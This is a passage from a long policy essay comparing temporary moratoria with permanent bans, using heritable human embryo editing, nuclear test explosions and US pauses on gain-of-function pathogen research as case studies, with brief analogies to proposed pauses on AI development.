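Yet the breach did not lead others to abandon the restriction. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for pregnancy, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he did not go ahead. Like Martin Cline's unauthorised gene therapy, the breach is only weak evidence that the rule is ineffective. The evidence is less certain here because the world learned of the twins only when He Jiankui chose to publicise them, and other breaches may have stayed secret.

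The summit's organisers responded less firmly than the Chinese court. Within days of learning that someone had ignored the moratorium, they were planning a route to the clinic. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalls the 2015 conditions and describes trials as still too risky, but it also says that "it is time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials" (quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

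### The laws in force

In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues published the best-known survey of national rules. Of the 106 countries they examined, 96 had relevant policies. Seventy-five of those prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted them, and the policies of the other 21 did not settle the question.

These figures are a better measure of how widely governments disapprove than of how well they could stop an experiment, because the survey counted guidelines as well as criminal laws. The prohibition in China's 2003 standards was a guideline, and it did not stop He Jiankui.

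The main international ban is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and medicine that opened for signature in 1997. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites it as evidence of a broad consensus, at least in Western countries, against modifying the human germline. The article allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. A doctor may still give a cancer treatment that might accidentally affect sperm, because that effect is not the aim.

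The ban has no end date, but members may leave on three months' notice. It binds about 30 European states. Germany stayed out because it found other parts of the convention too permissive, and Britain because it found the convention too strict. Both countries make implanting edited embryos a crime under their own laws. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee reviewed Article 13 and concluded in 2022 that there were no grounds to change it.

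China strengthened its law after the scandal. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime there, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

The United States has no such criminal law. Instead, Congress uses an annual rider to restrict the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear any clinical trial of a new drug or biological product. The first version became law on 18 December 2015, two weeks after the Washington summit (Cohen and Adashi, 2016, *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*). It barred the FDA from spending money to review applications for trials that involve deliberately making or altering a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change.

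American trials may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects. A rider that only stopped the FDA from reading applications could therefore have allowed embryo-editing trials to begin without review. Congress prevented this by treating such applications as never received, so the 30 days never start.

| Restriction | Who must comply | What happens if nobody acts |
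|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit conditions | Scientists who accept them | They continue |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | About 30 European states | It continues |
| China's criminal law | Anyone in China | It continues |
| US rider | The FDA, and so anyone who needs its permission | It lapses with the year's spending law |

The rider came close to lapsing in 2019. Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, left it out of a draft spending bill that May, but the full committee restored it by voice vote in June, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Nita Lowey, the committee's chair, disliked a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of each case. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a breast cancer survivor with an inherited mutation, hoped editing might one day remove the mutation from her family. Bishop and Lowey still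 accepted the rider, which Bishop described as a safeguard until the committees that write health policy took up the subject. Those committees have not replaced it with a permanent law.

Congress may also have blocked more than it intended. Cohen and Adashi pointed out that the wording halted the FDA's review of mitochondrial donation, the egg-donor technique that Germany's ban very likely covered too. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015, and by July 2025 doctors there had reported eight births.

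According to Johnson (2017), the rider does not restrict private laboratory research, and neither does an older rider that bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos.

### Whether to call it a moratorium

In March 2019 Eric Lander, a geneticist who led the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, and 17 colleagues proposed replacing the informal stop with an explicit one. The group included Charpentier, Berg and Baylis. They asked governments to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, justified the particular use and showed that its own society broadly agreed.

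They wanted nations to "voluntarily commit" to the framework (quoted in BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*) while keeping the right to decide for themselves. They did not want a treaty or a permanent ban.

Baltimore disagreed with Berg, his ally in 1974. He said the summits had deliberately avoided the word "moratorium" because people associated it with firm rules, and he wanted a policy that could change with the science. Doudna also declined to sign. She favoured strict regulation over a new declaration and thought the proposal largely repeated earlier discussions. Critics could point out that He Jiankui had already ignored existing rules, so another voluntary rule might not have stopped him.

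These objections are partly right, since a declaration does not help much against someone working in secret. But the flexible language of earlier statements had a drawback too. He Jiankui cited the academies' 2017 report in support of his experiment, and a clear "no" for five years would have been harder to read as conditional permission. The proposal would also have required countries to give notice before a trial, which the summit statements did not.

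No international agreement followed. A third summit, in London in 2023, again concluded that the technology was not ready for pregnancies. In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). ISCT (2025) cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of uses while other treatments were improving quickly, and the absence of global ethical agreement.

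Many members of these organisations develop treatments for patients, and they have the same commercial reason for caution that Lanphier's group gave in 2015. A scandal over edited babies could hurt their products, so their restraint is credible, but they would also lose little by giving up embryo editing. Most of the companies that want to edit embryos are new.

In August 2026, Smith and Hunt argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years", and for a moratorium until robust ethical, legal and governance arrangements exist. A deadline alone would at least force a review in the mid-2030s. Adding a condition that nobody has defined removes much of that advantage, because opponents could extend the moratorium indefinitely by saying the arrangements were still inadequate.

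### The companies that want to end it

Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, told NPR (2025) that her company wanted to edit embryos "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company, first called Manhattan Project and then Manhattan Genomics, was the first to announce such plans publicly. It shut down in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics in New York, which by September was testing its gene-repair methods on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

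Preventive has said it wants to find out whether editing can be safe enough to correct devastating diseases. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, has promoted the idea of wider access to "smart genes".

Some of these companies have considered working abroad. Undark cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries whose bans had exceptions, according to the 2020 survey. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has discussed gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Berry thought a well-funded team could start a pregnancy overseas within one or two years, but the three gene-therapy bodies estimated that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade".

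Origin Genomics has promised to operate only in the United States. Tie has instead pointed to state "right to try" laws, which give some patients access to experimental treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The plan looks doubtful because such laws generally cover treatments that have completed a first safety trial, and the rider prevents that trial from starting.

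Patent owners impose another limit. The Broad Institute, which licenses base and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid using either technique to modify the human germline. It can enforce those contracts in court without waiting for Congress, though non-profit institutions do not need a written licence for internal research.

The science remains unsettled. Researchers from Columbia University and the company Genomic Prediction reported efficient and precise base editing in human embryos, but *Chemical & Engineering News* wrote in a June 2026 headline that base editing in embryos "fixes some mutations and creates others". Scientists may also disagree more than the official statements suggest. A journalist wrote in a 2026 column that researchers had privately expressed support for a more liberal approach.

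So far the companies have not changed American law. On 4 June 2026 the House passed a spending bill that keeps the rider as Section 734 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill in November. Congress had meanwhile approved temporary funding only until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Temporary funding normally extends existing riders, but Congress must vote again for the prohibition to continue after that date.

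The American ban has lasted about eleven years through a series of short renewals. Supporters have had to win each renewal, but the rider is attached to a large bill that Congress needs to pass for other reasons. To remove the rider, opponents would have to make embryo editing important enough to fight over, and until 2025 almost no company had a reason to try.

### Can anyone show that society agrees?

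Regulators have familiar ways to judge whether a treatment is safe, even if mosaicism makes that unusually hard, but they have no comparable way to judge "broad societal consensus". The 2015 organisers did not specify whose society they meant, how much agreement would be enough or who would decide that it existed. They also asked for agreement on each "proposed application", so agreement on edits to prevent sickle cell disease would not cover edits to lower the risk of heart disease.

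Supporters of editing have pointed to opinion polls. Armstrong has shown favourable results from the Pew Research Center, and Berry cited a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries surveyed approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. But in the same survey, majorities in 16 of those countries considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

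Better polling would not remove the difficulty. In 2024, Sam Riedijk, a medical psychologist in the Netherlands, and her colleagues reviewed ten years of public-engagement studies. The participants tended to be highly educated and mostly white, and researchers often asked for opinions without asking about the values behind them. People may agree that editing should be for "serious" disease and still disagree about whether deafness qualifies.

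Agreement across countries is even less likely. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) describes important international differences in values and health care, which have produced very different regulations. If the consensus must be global, the members of the Oviedo Convention could block it by keeping their current law.

A single country can do better by choosing a procedure for making the decision. Before allowing mitochondrial donation, Britain commissioned scientific reviews and held a public consultation. The House of Commons then voted 382 to 128 in favour in February 2015. The decision was legitimate, but it wasn't a consensus in the ordinary sense, because the Church of England and the Catholic Church had both raised objections. The Cambridge study board on recombinant DNA played a similar role for one city in 1977.

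But even a fair national vote would not satisfy people who believe that altering human heredity is wrong, so this is partly what Herzog and Parson call a principled-conflict moratorium. One country's parliament also cannot represent people elsewhere whose descendants might inherit the edits.

The organisers of the 2023 summit wrote in their conclusion that "societal discussion and policy debate" had not finished, and did not mention consensus there. Finishing a debate is easier than reaching consensus, since a debate can end in a vote that many people lose, but these organisers too did not say who would declare the debate over.

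When the condition for lifting a moratorium is undefined, opponents can always find enough disagreement to keep it in place, which makes it permanent in practice. A company can also announce that a favourable poll has met the condition and go ahead in a country that permits it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has the same weakness, since its signatories would lift a ban only with broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

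Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American rider had "held a line" and given people time to discuss whether the stop should be temporary or permanent. He also thought scientists were becoming less willing to have that discussion. Of the main proposals, the 2019 plan came closest to giving the discussion an end point, because a government would have had to announce its intention and then spend about two years consulting. But the plan let each government judge whether its own society agreed, even one that had already decided to proceed.

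## Nuclear test explosions: both forms tried on one activity

Governments have tried to stop nuclear test explosions both temporarily and permanently. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused all testing in 1958, but the pause collapsed in less than three years. In 1963 they signed a treaty permanently banning some kinds of test, and all three stopped those tests. The United States began another pause in 1992, which still held in late 2026. A treaty to replace it with a permanent ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect.

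Nuclear testing is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between moratoria and permanent bans, since the activity and most of the states stayed the same throughout. The comparison is still rough because the restrictions also differed in what they covered and in how easily anyone could detect a violation.

| Restriction | What it covers | What happens if nobody acts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
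| 1958 moratorium | All tests by three powers | It expires after a year | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| 1963 treaty | Tests in the air, in space and under water | It continues | The three original members stopped these tests |
| 1992 US law | All American tests | A short stop, limited testing, then a conditional ban | No American test since |
| 1996 treaty | All nuclear explosions | It never takes effect | No signatory has openly tested since |

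### The pause of 1958

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. Weapons laboratories needed tests to find out whether new designs worked, but the explosions scattered radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests grew around the world.

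The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They proposed 170 monitoring posts, which they thought would detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (5,000 tonnes of TNT, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb). On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would open on 31 October. All three countries carried out more tests in September and October, before the talks opened.

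The pause began with none of the monitoring posts in place. Each government relied on its own instruments and its rivals' word, and the negotiators were supposed to settle verification during the pause. In Herzog and Parson's terms, it was a bargaining moratorium.

The bargaining failed mainly over inspections. An explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over such visits. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". American scientists made agreement more difficult in January 1959 by announcing that underground tests were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. The Americans had overestimated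 the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years.

The original pledge ran out at the end of 1959, and Eisenhower declared the United States free to test, though he promised to announce any resumption in advance. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The two sides came close to a deal that spring, until the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

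### How the Soviet Union resumed

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting that testing would resume. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, was the only person to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The Soviet government announced the decision on 31 August, during a crisis over West Berlin, and tested a weapon the next day. American monitors counted 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (a million tonnes of TNT). The largest, on 30 October, was a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful weapon ever exploded.

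President John F. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", in words reprinted in Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. The pace of the tests supports this, because the Soviet Union could hardly have readied so many devices after July unless its laboratories had kept designing them during the pause. The moratorium allowed this design work because it covered only explosions. The United States, meanwhile, had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, and it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

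But better preparation explains only part of the Soviet lead. Despite the state of their facilities, the Americans managed a small underground explosion on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet test. They took longer to resume atmospheric tests partly for political reasons. Time's *Decision to Test* describes months of hesitation and debate in Washington. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds great reluctance in London, which mattered because the Americans wanted to use Britain's test site at Christmas Island. Preparation also doesn't explain why Khrushchev chose to resume testing. His military was pressing him to test, the inspection talks had stalled, and he was in the middle of a confrontation over Berlin.

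The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. That averages about 50 a year from the start of the pause to the end of 1962, compared with just under 40 atmospheric tests a year from 1953 to 1958. The comparison is inexact because the 50 includes underground tests, but the pause appears to have delayed testing without reducing it. Critics of a pause in AI development fear a similar effect, known as overhang, in which progress accumulates during a pause and arrives quickly once the pause ends.

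The tests also brought the Soviet Union military gains. According to Time's *The Grimmest Meeting*, American scientists concluded that the Soviets could now get far more explosive power from each pound of weapon. By early 1962 Kennedy wanted any new agreement to include ways to inspect test preparations as well as detect tests. Such an agreement would have been even harder to negotiate, because much of the preparation looks like the ordinary work of a weapons laboratory.

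### The 1963 treaty and the tests it allowed

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides more interested in an agreement, but they still could not settle how many inspections to allow. The United States had come down from 20 a year to eight or ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. In the summer of 1963, the two sides gave up on a complete ban and agreed on a partial ban that needed no inspectors.

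The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no end date, though members may leave on three months' notice. Governments could detect most of these explosions from abroad, often by their fallout. They could not reliably detect underground tests, so the treaty allowed those as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

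The three original members have not tested in the atmosphere since. France and China refused to sign. France had held 50 atmospheric tests in the Pacific by the mid-1970s, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

Testing moved underground, so it did not slow down much. Of the 928 tests at the Nevada site, only 100 were atmospheric, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health but conclude that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep testing in every environment, accepted the treaty after the White House agreed to conditions on future tests and monitoring.

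The permanent treaty of 1963 banned less than the failed moratorium had, and the tests it did ban were easy to detect and could mostly be replaced with underground ones. A moratorium with the same scope might have lasted just as well. The treaty form probably helped by requiring notice. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing a day after announcing that it would, whereas a state leaving the 1963 treaty must give the other members three months' notice, which gives them time to apply pressure or prepare.

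### How nine months became more than three decades

The end of the Cold War reduced the demand for new warheads. The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1990 and France in April 1992. On 3 August 1992 the US Senate voted 68 to 26 for a moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush opposed (Los Angeles Times, *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*). Its supporters put it in a spending bill that also funded the Supercollider, a giant particle accelerator in Bush's home state of Texas. The Independent reported that Bush wanted that money in an election year, and he signed the bill on 2 October.

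The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment, named after its Senate sponsors, had three stages:

- no American tests before 1 July 1993
- up to 15 tests between then and 30 September 1996, for limited purposes such as checking the safety and reliability of existing weapons
- no tests after that "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", in which case the prohibition ends.

The United States held none of the 15 tests. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests" (White House (1993)). He argued that American tests would lead other countries to resume testing and undercut efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

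China tested that October. It had never joined the moratorium and pointed out that it had conducted 39 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States. Clinton ordered officials to prepare for tests the following year, but none took place, and he extended the moratorium twice more. The last extension was to run until a comprehensive treaty took effect, provided that states had signed one by 30 September 1996 (Medalia 2002, *Nuclear Weapons*). The treaty opened for signature six days before that deadline but has never taken effect, so the extension has never ended.

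Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid anticipated this. In June 1996 they proposed letting the United States test after the cut-off date if the Senate had not approved a treaty (Congressional Record, 1996). The Clinton administration objected that the proposal could derail the negotiations, and it did not become law.

The legal ban on U.S. testing lasted less than two years. Under the plain wording of the 1992 law, it ended when India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. American presidents have since chosen not to test. In December 2025 Congress moved the clause to a different part of the U.S. Code but kept the condition that a foreign test lifts the ban (*Testing of nuclear weapons*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) treated the clause as a new authorisation to test, although its wording dated from 1992.

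The moratorium survived the loss of its legal basis partly because resuming tests takes effort and continuing the moratorium takes none. The United States plans to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. A president who wants a test therefore has to stand by that decision for two or three years, through budget votes and probably protests in Nevada.

### A permanent treaty that has not taken effect

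The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions and has no end date. By October 2026 it had 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). But it takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023.

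Under this rule, none of the 44 has to accept the treaty's full obligations while another stays outside, but any one of them can keep it from taking effect. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. India's foreign secretary later told an American senator not to expect India to sign a treaty that the United States considered flawed. Russia gave a similar reason in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty, and that it would not test unless the United States did.

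The treaty still has some force because signatories must not act against its object and purpose, as Rusten (2026) points out in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*. Only three countries are known for certain to have tested since it opened for signature, and none of them ever signed. India and Pakistan each announced several tests in May 1998 and then declared moratoria. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

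For thirty years, voluntary stops to testing have largely achieved what the permanent treaty was meant to achieve. The treaty helped by giving those stops a common standard and a monitoring network. Its stations monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive material. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the size that the Geneva experts hoped to detect in 1958.

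Seismic data can also clear a country wrongly suspected of testing. In August 1997 American officials thought a tremor in the Arctic might have been a Russian weapon test. An expert panel convened by the CIA later placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, away from the Russian test site, and the White House dropped the claim.

Very small explosions can still escape detection. A state can also muffle a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The physicist Edward Teller was already using this possibility to argue against a test ban in 1958. On-site inspections could resolve some doubtful cases, but the treaty permits them only once it is in force.

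### Substitutes for testing

The United States could stop testing because it found other ways to maintain its weapons. In 1993 it set up its stockpile stewardship programme, which relies on computer simulation, data from past tests and subcritical experiments. These experiments use explosives to put plutonium under great pressure without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of them by May 2024. Rusten notes that the energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that there is no technical or military need for explosive tests.

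The substitutes also made a stricter treaty possible. In *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) called for a ban with no exemption for small explosions, relying on stewardship to keep the arsenal reliable. France had a similar plan. It held its last six tests in 1995 and early 1996, reportedly in part to develop a computer simulation that would make further tests unnecessary.

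Simulation works best for countries that have already run many tests, because scientists check their models against real explosions. China stopped in 1996 after about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in November 2025 that a return to testing would help Russia and China catch up. The American moratorium is therefore partly self-interested. China's restraint is stronger evidence that the general halt to testing restrains governments to some degree, since China probably had more to gain from testing.

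Better substitutes for testing also make a test ban less likely to slow the arms race, as its supporters in the 1950s and 1960s hoped it would. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a fusion plant under construction in New Mexico that would subject weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast, partly to check that new designs have the desired effect. As such work becomes easier, a government gives up less by not testing, so the ban restrains its weapons programme less.

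### The American order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but these tested delivery systems and involved no nuclear explosions. PBS's *Trump’s remarks on nuclear testing upend decades of U.S. policy* pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, runs American nuclear tests. Within days the energy secretary said that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

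Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, responded by telling officials to draw up proposals for preparing a test, while his spokesman said that Russia would test only if the United States did. For the first time, the United States also voted against the UN's annual resolution supporting the CTBT, which passed by 168 votes to one.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear tests. He said China hid one of them, on 22 June 2020, by decoupling. China called the charge "outright lies". The treaty's sensors recorded two tiny tremors that day, 12 seconds apart, but both were far below the 500-tonne level and their cause could not be determined from the data. American officials have contradicted one another. The CIA's director said in late 2025 that Russia and China had both tested nuclear weapons, while the admiral nominated to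 command American nuclear forces told senators that neither had conducted an explosive test.

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a test. The United States, Britain and France apply a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction. Russia and China may think the treaty allows some experiments just above that threshold.

The negotiators of 1958 had faced the same problem and could not agree on how to handle an ambiguous tremor at a site that outsiders could not visit. On 30 September 2026 the agency that maintains American warheads set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the accusations against China. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear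 site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Visitors with neutron detectors could establish whether an experiment had started a chain reaction, and the countries could arrange such visits without waiting for the treaty to take effect.

By November 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive testing, but its restraint and Russia's now openly depend on each other, since Trump has promised to match other countries' tests and Putin has promised to respond to American ones. The tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea did not set off a wider return to testing, probably because the largest nuclear powers did not compare their arsenals with those countries' arsenals. A test by one of the largest powers would be much harder for the others to ignore.

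## Dangerous pathogen research: repeated pauses on the same work

Scientists and officials have never agreed on which experiments a restriction on dangerous pathogen research should cover. By contrast, governments disagree about what counts as a nuclear test mainly when the explosion is very small. Scientists and officials have paused much the same pathogen work three times since 2012, and the third pause was still running in late 2026.

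| Pause | Who had to stop | Projects | Exit condition | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Flu researchers who agreed to it | No official count | None beyond a planned 60 days | US rules came a month after the pause ended |
| October 2014 | Scientists seeking or using federal money | 21 halted, 10 of them later exempted | A new federal policy | Took just over three years |
| May 2025 | Scientists seeking or using federal money | About 40 suspended | A new federal policy, later also guidance and a review board | Policy over ten months late |

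### Why scientists make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an infectious agent or toxin new abilities or enhances existing ones. These can include the ability to cause disease, to spread and to infect new species, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Taken literally, the term covers a lot of ordinary biology, but the dispute is about the small part that could produce a pathogen able to start a pandemic.

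Supporters want to know which changes would make an animal virus dangerous to people, so that they can watch for those changes in nature and begin work on vaccines and drugs before an outbreak. Critics fear that an altered virus will escape by accident, and many of them doubt that the knowledge is worth the risk. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, has said the research "does not protect us from pandemics" (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). He also believes such research in Wuhan, China, created the virus that causes COVID-19. Other scientists think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

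Weakened organisms helped end the recombinant DNA pause, but they are of limited use in dangerous pathogen research. A virologist studying how a virus spreads often needs one that spreads well, so safety depends much more on buildings, equipment and careful staff.

### The voluntary pause of 2012

In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers declared a 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They continued other research on the virus, including studies of the strains already circulating in birds.

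The pause was voluntary, and no signatory is known to have broken it. As with recombinant DNA in 1974, few laboratories could do the work and their leaders knew one another. But the signatories did not specify what had to happen before they would resume the research. They wanted time to explain its benefits and to let governments consider the risks. Sixty days proved far too short, and they extended the pause until January 2013.

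Even then, the American government had not finished its rules. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the government released two documents on 21 February, a month after the researchers ended their pause. The scientists had anticipated the delay and said that work should resume only in countries that had settled their requirements, so those with American funding had to keep waiting.

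### The funding pause of 2014

The Obama administration imposed the second pause in October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories. It stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread through the air between mammals. It asked scientists with private money or existing federal grants to stop such experiments voluntarily.

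The NIH initially halted 21 projects. Before the pause ended, it exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, a coronavirus that causes severe and often fatal illness. The exemptions were a sensible way to correct a broad rule, but they also suggest that the first attempt to identify dangerous experiments had included many that officials did not want to stop.

This pause had a clearer condition for ending than the one in 2012. It would last until the government had completed a review and adopted a new policy. A federal advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals, and the NIH lifted the pause. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) described the framework as an extra layer of review before the final funding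 decision.

### A review panel with little to review

Under the 2017 framework, the NIH referred a proposal to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services if the work seemed likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The panel reviewed only the proposals that the NIH referred. It weighed their risks against their benefits and advised the NIH, which decided whether to fund them.

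The panel had examined only three projects by 2021. Britschgi writes that it reviewed a handful in total and that almost all went ahead without modification. Critics suspected that the NIH was failing to refer dangerous projects, since an agency that wants to fund a project has little reason to send it for another review. The low number could also mean that few scientists were proposing such work. Outsiders could not easily tell which explanation was right because the panel worked in private.

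The best-known dispute concerned coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the NIH supported during the 2014 pause and afterwards. Critics regard them as gain-of-function research that the pause should have stopped and the panel should have reviewed. NIH officials maintained that the work fell outside the definition. The definition was loose enough for informed people to disagree about whether it covered these experiments, which left the officials who applied it a great deal of discretion.

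In May 2024 the Biden administration published a replacement policy that would have put more studies through special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). People on both sides of the debate liked the new definitions. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who worries about obstructing useful research, was also largely positive. Lipsitch's main complaint was that the public would still learn little about the research under review. The policy also left funding agencies to decide which proposals needed the closest scrutiny.

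Universities spent a year preparing for the new rules. The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025).

### The 2025 order and its replacement policy

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" "at least until" the White House science office had completed a new policy. The order required that policy within 120 days, by 2 September.

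The NIH responded quickly with its *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice dated 18 June that ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and in other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. It gave grant holders until 30 June to search their own projects for anything that met the definition. The order let agencies make exceptions if they reported them, but the NIH refused to accept requests for exceptions. In July it suspended about 40 projects.

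There was still no policy in September. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH before losing that role in August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. He said officials were arguing over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

The policy finally appeared in July 2026, dated the 20th. In it, the United States Government (2026) divides research on pathogens into two main groups:

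- *Dangerous gain-of-function research* can no longer receive federal money. It covers work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Creating mirror organisms also counts.
- *Potential dangerous gain-of-function research* could lead to one of those outcomes. It may receive money only after a new review board has advised on whether it belongs in the prohibited group.

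The board should normally report within 90 days. Agencies can ask for a faster review in a declared emergency or when the work is critical to national security, provided they expect the benefits to exceed the risks. Research in countries of concern, such as China, also loses federal funding.

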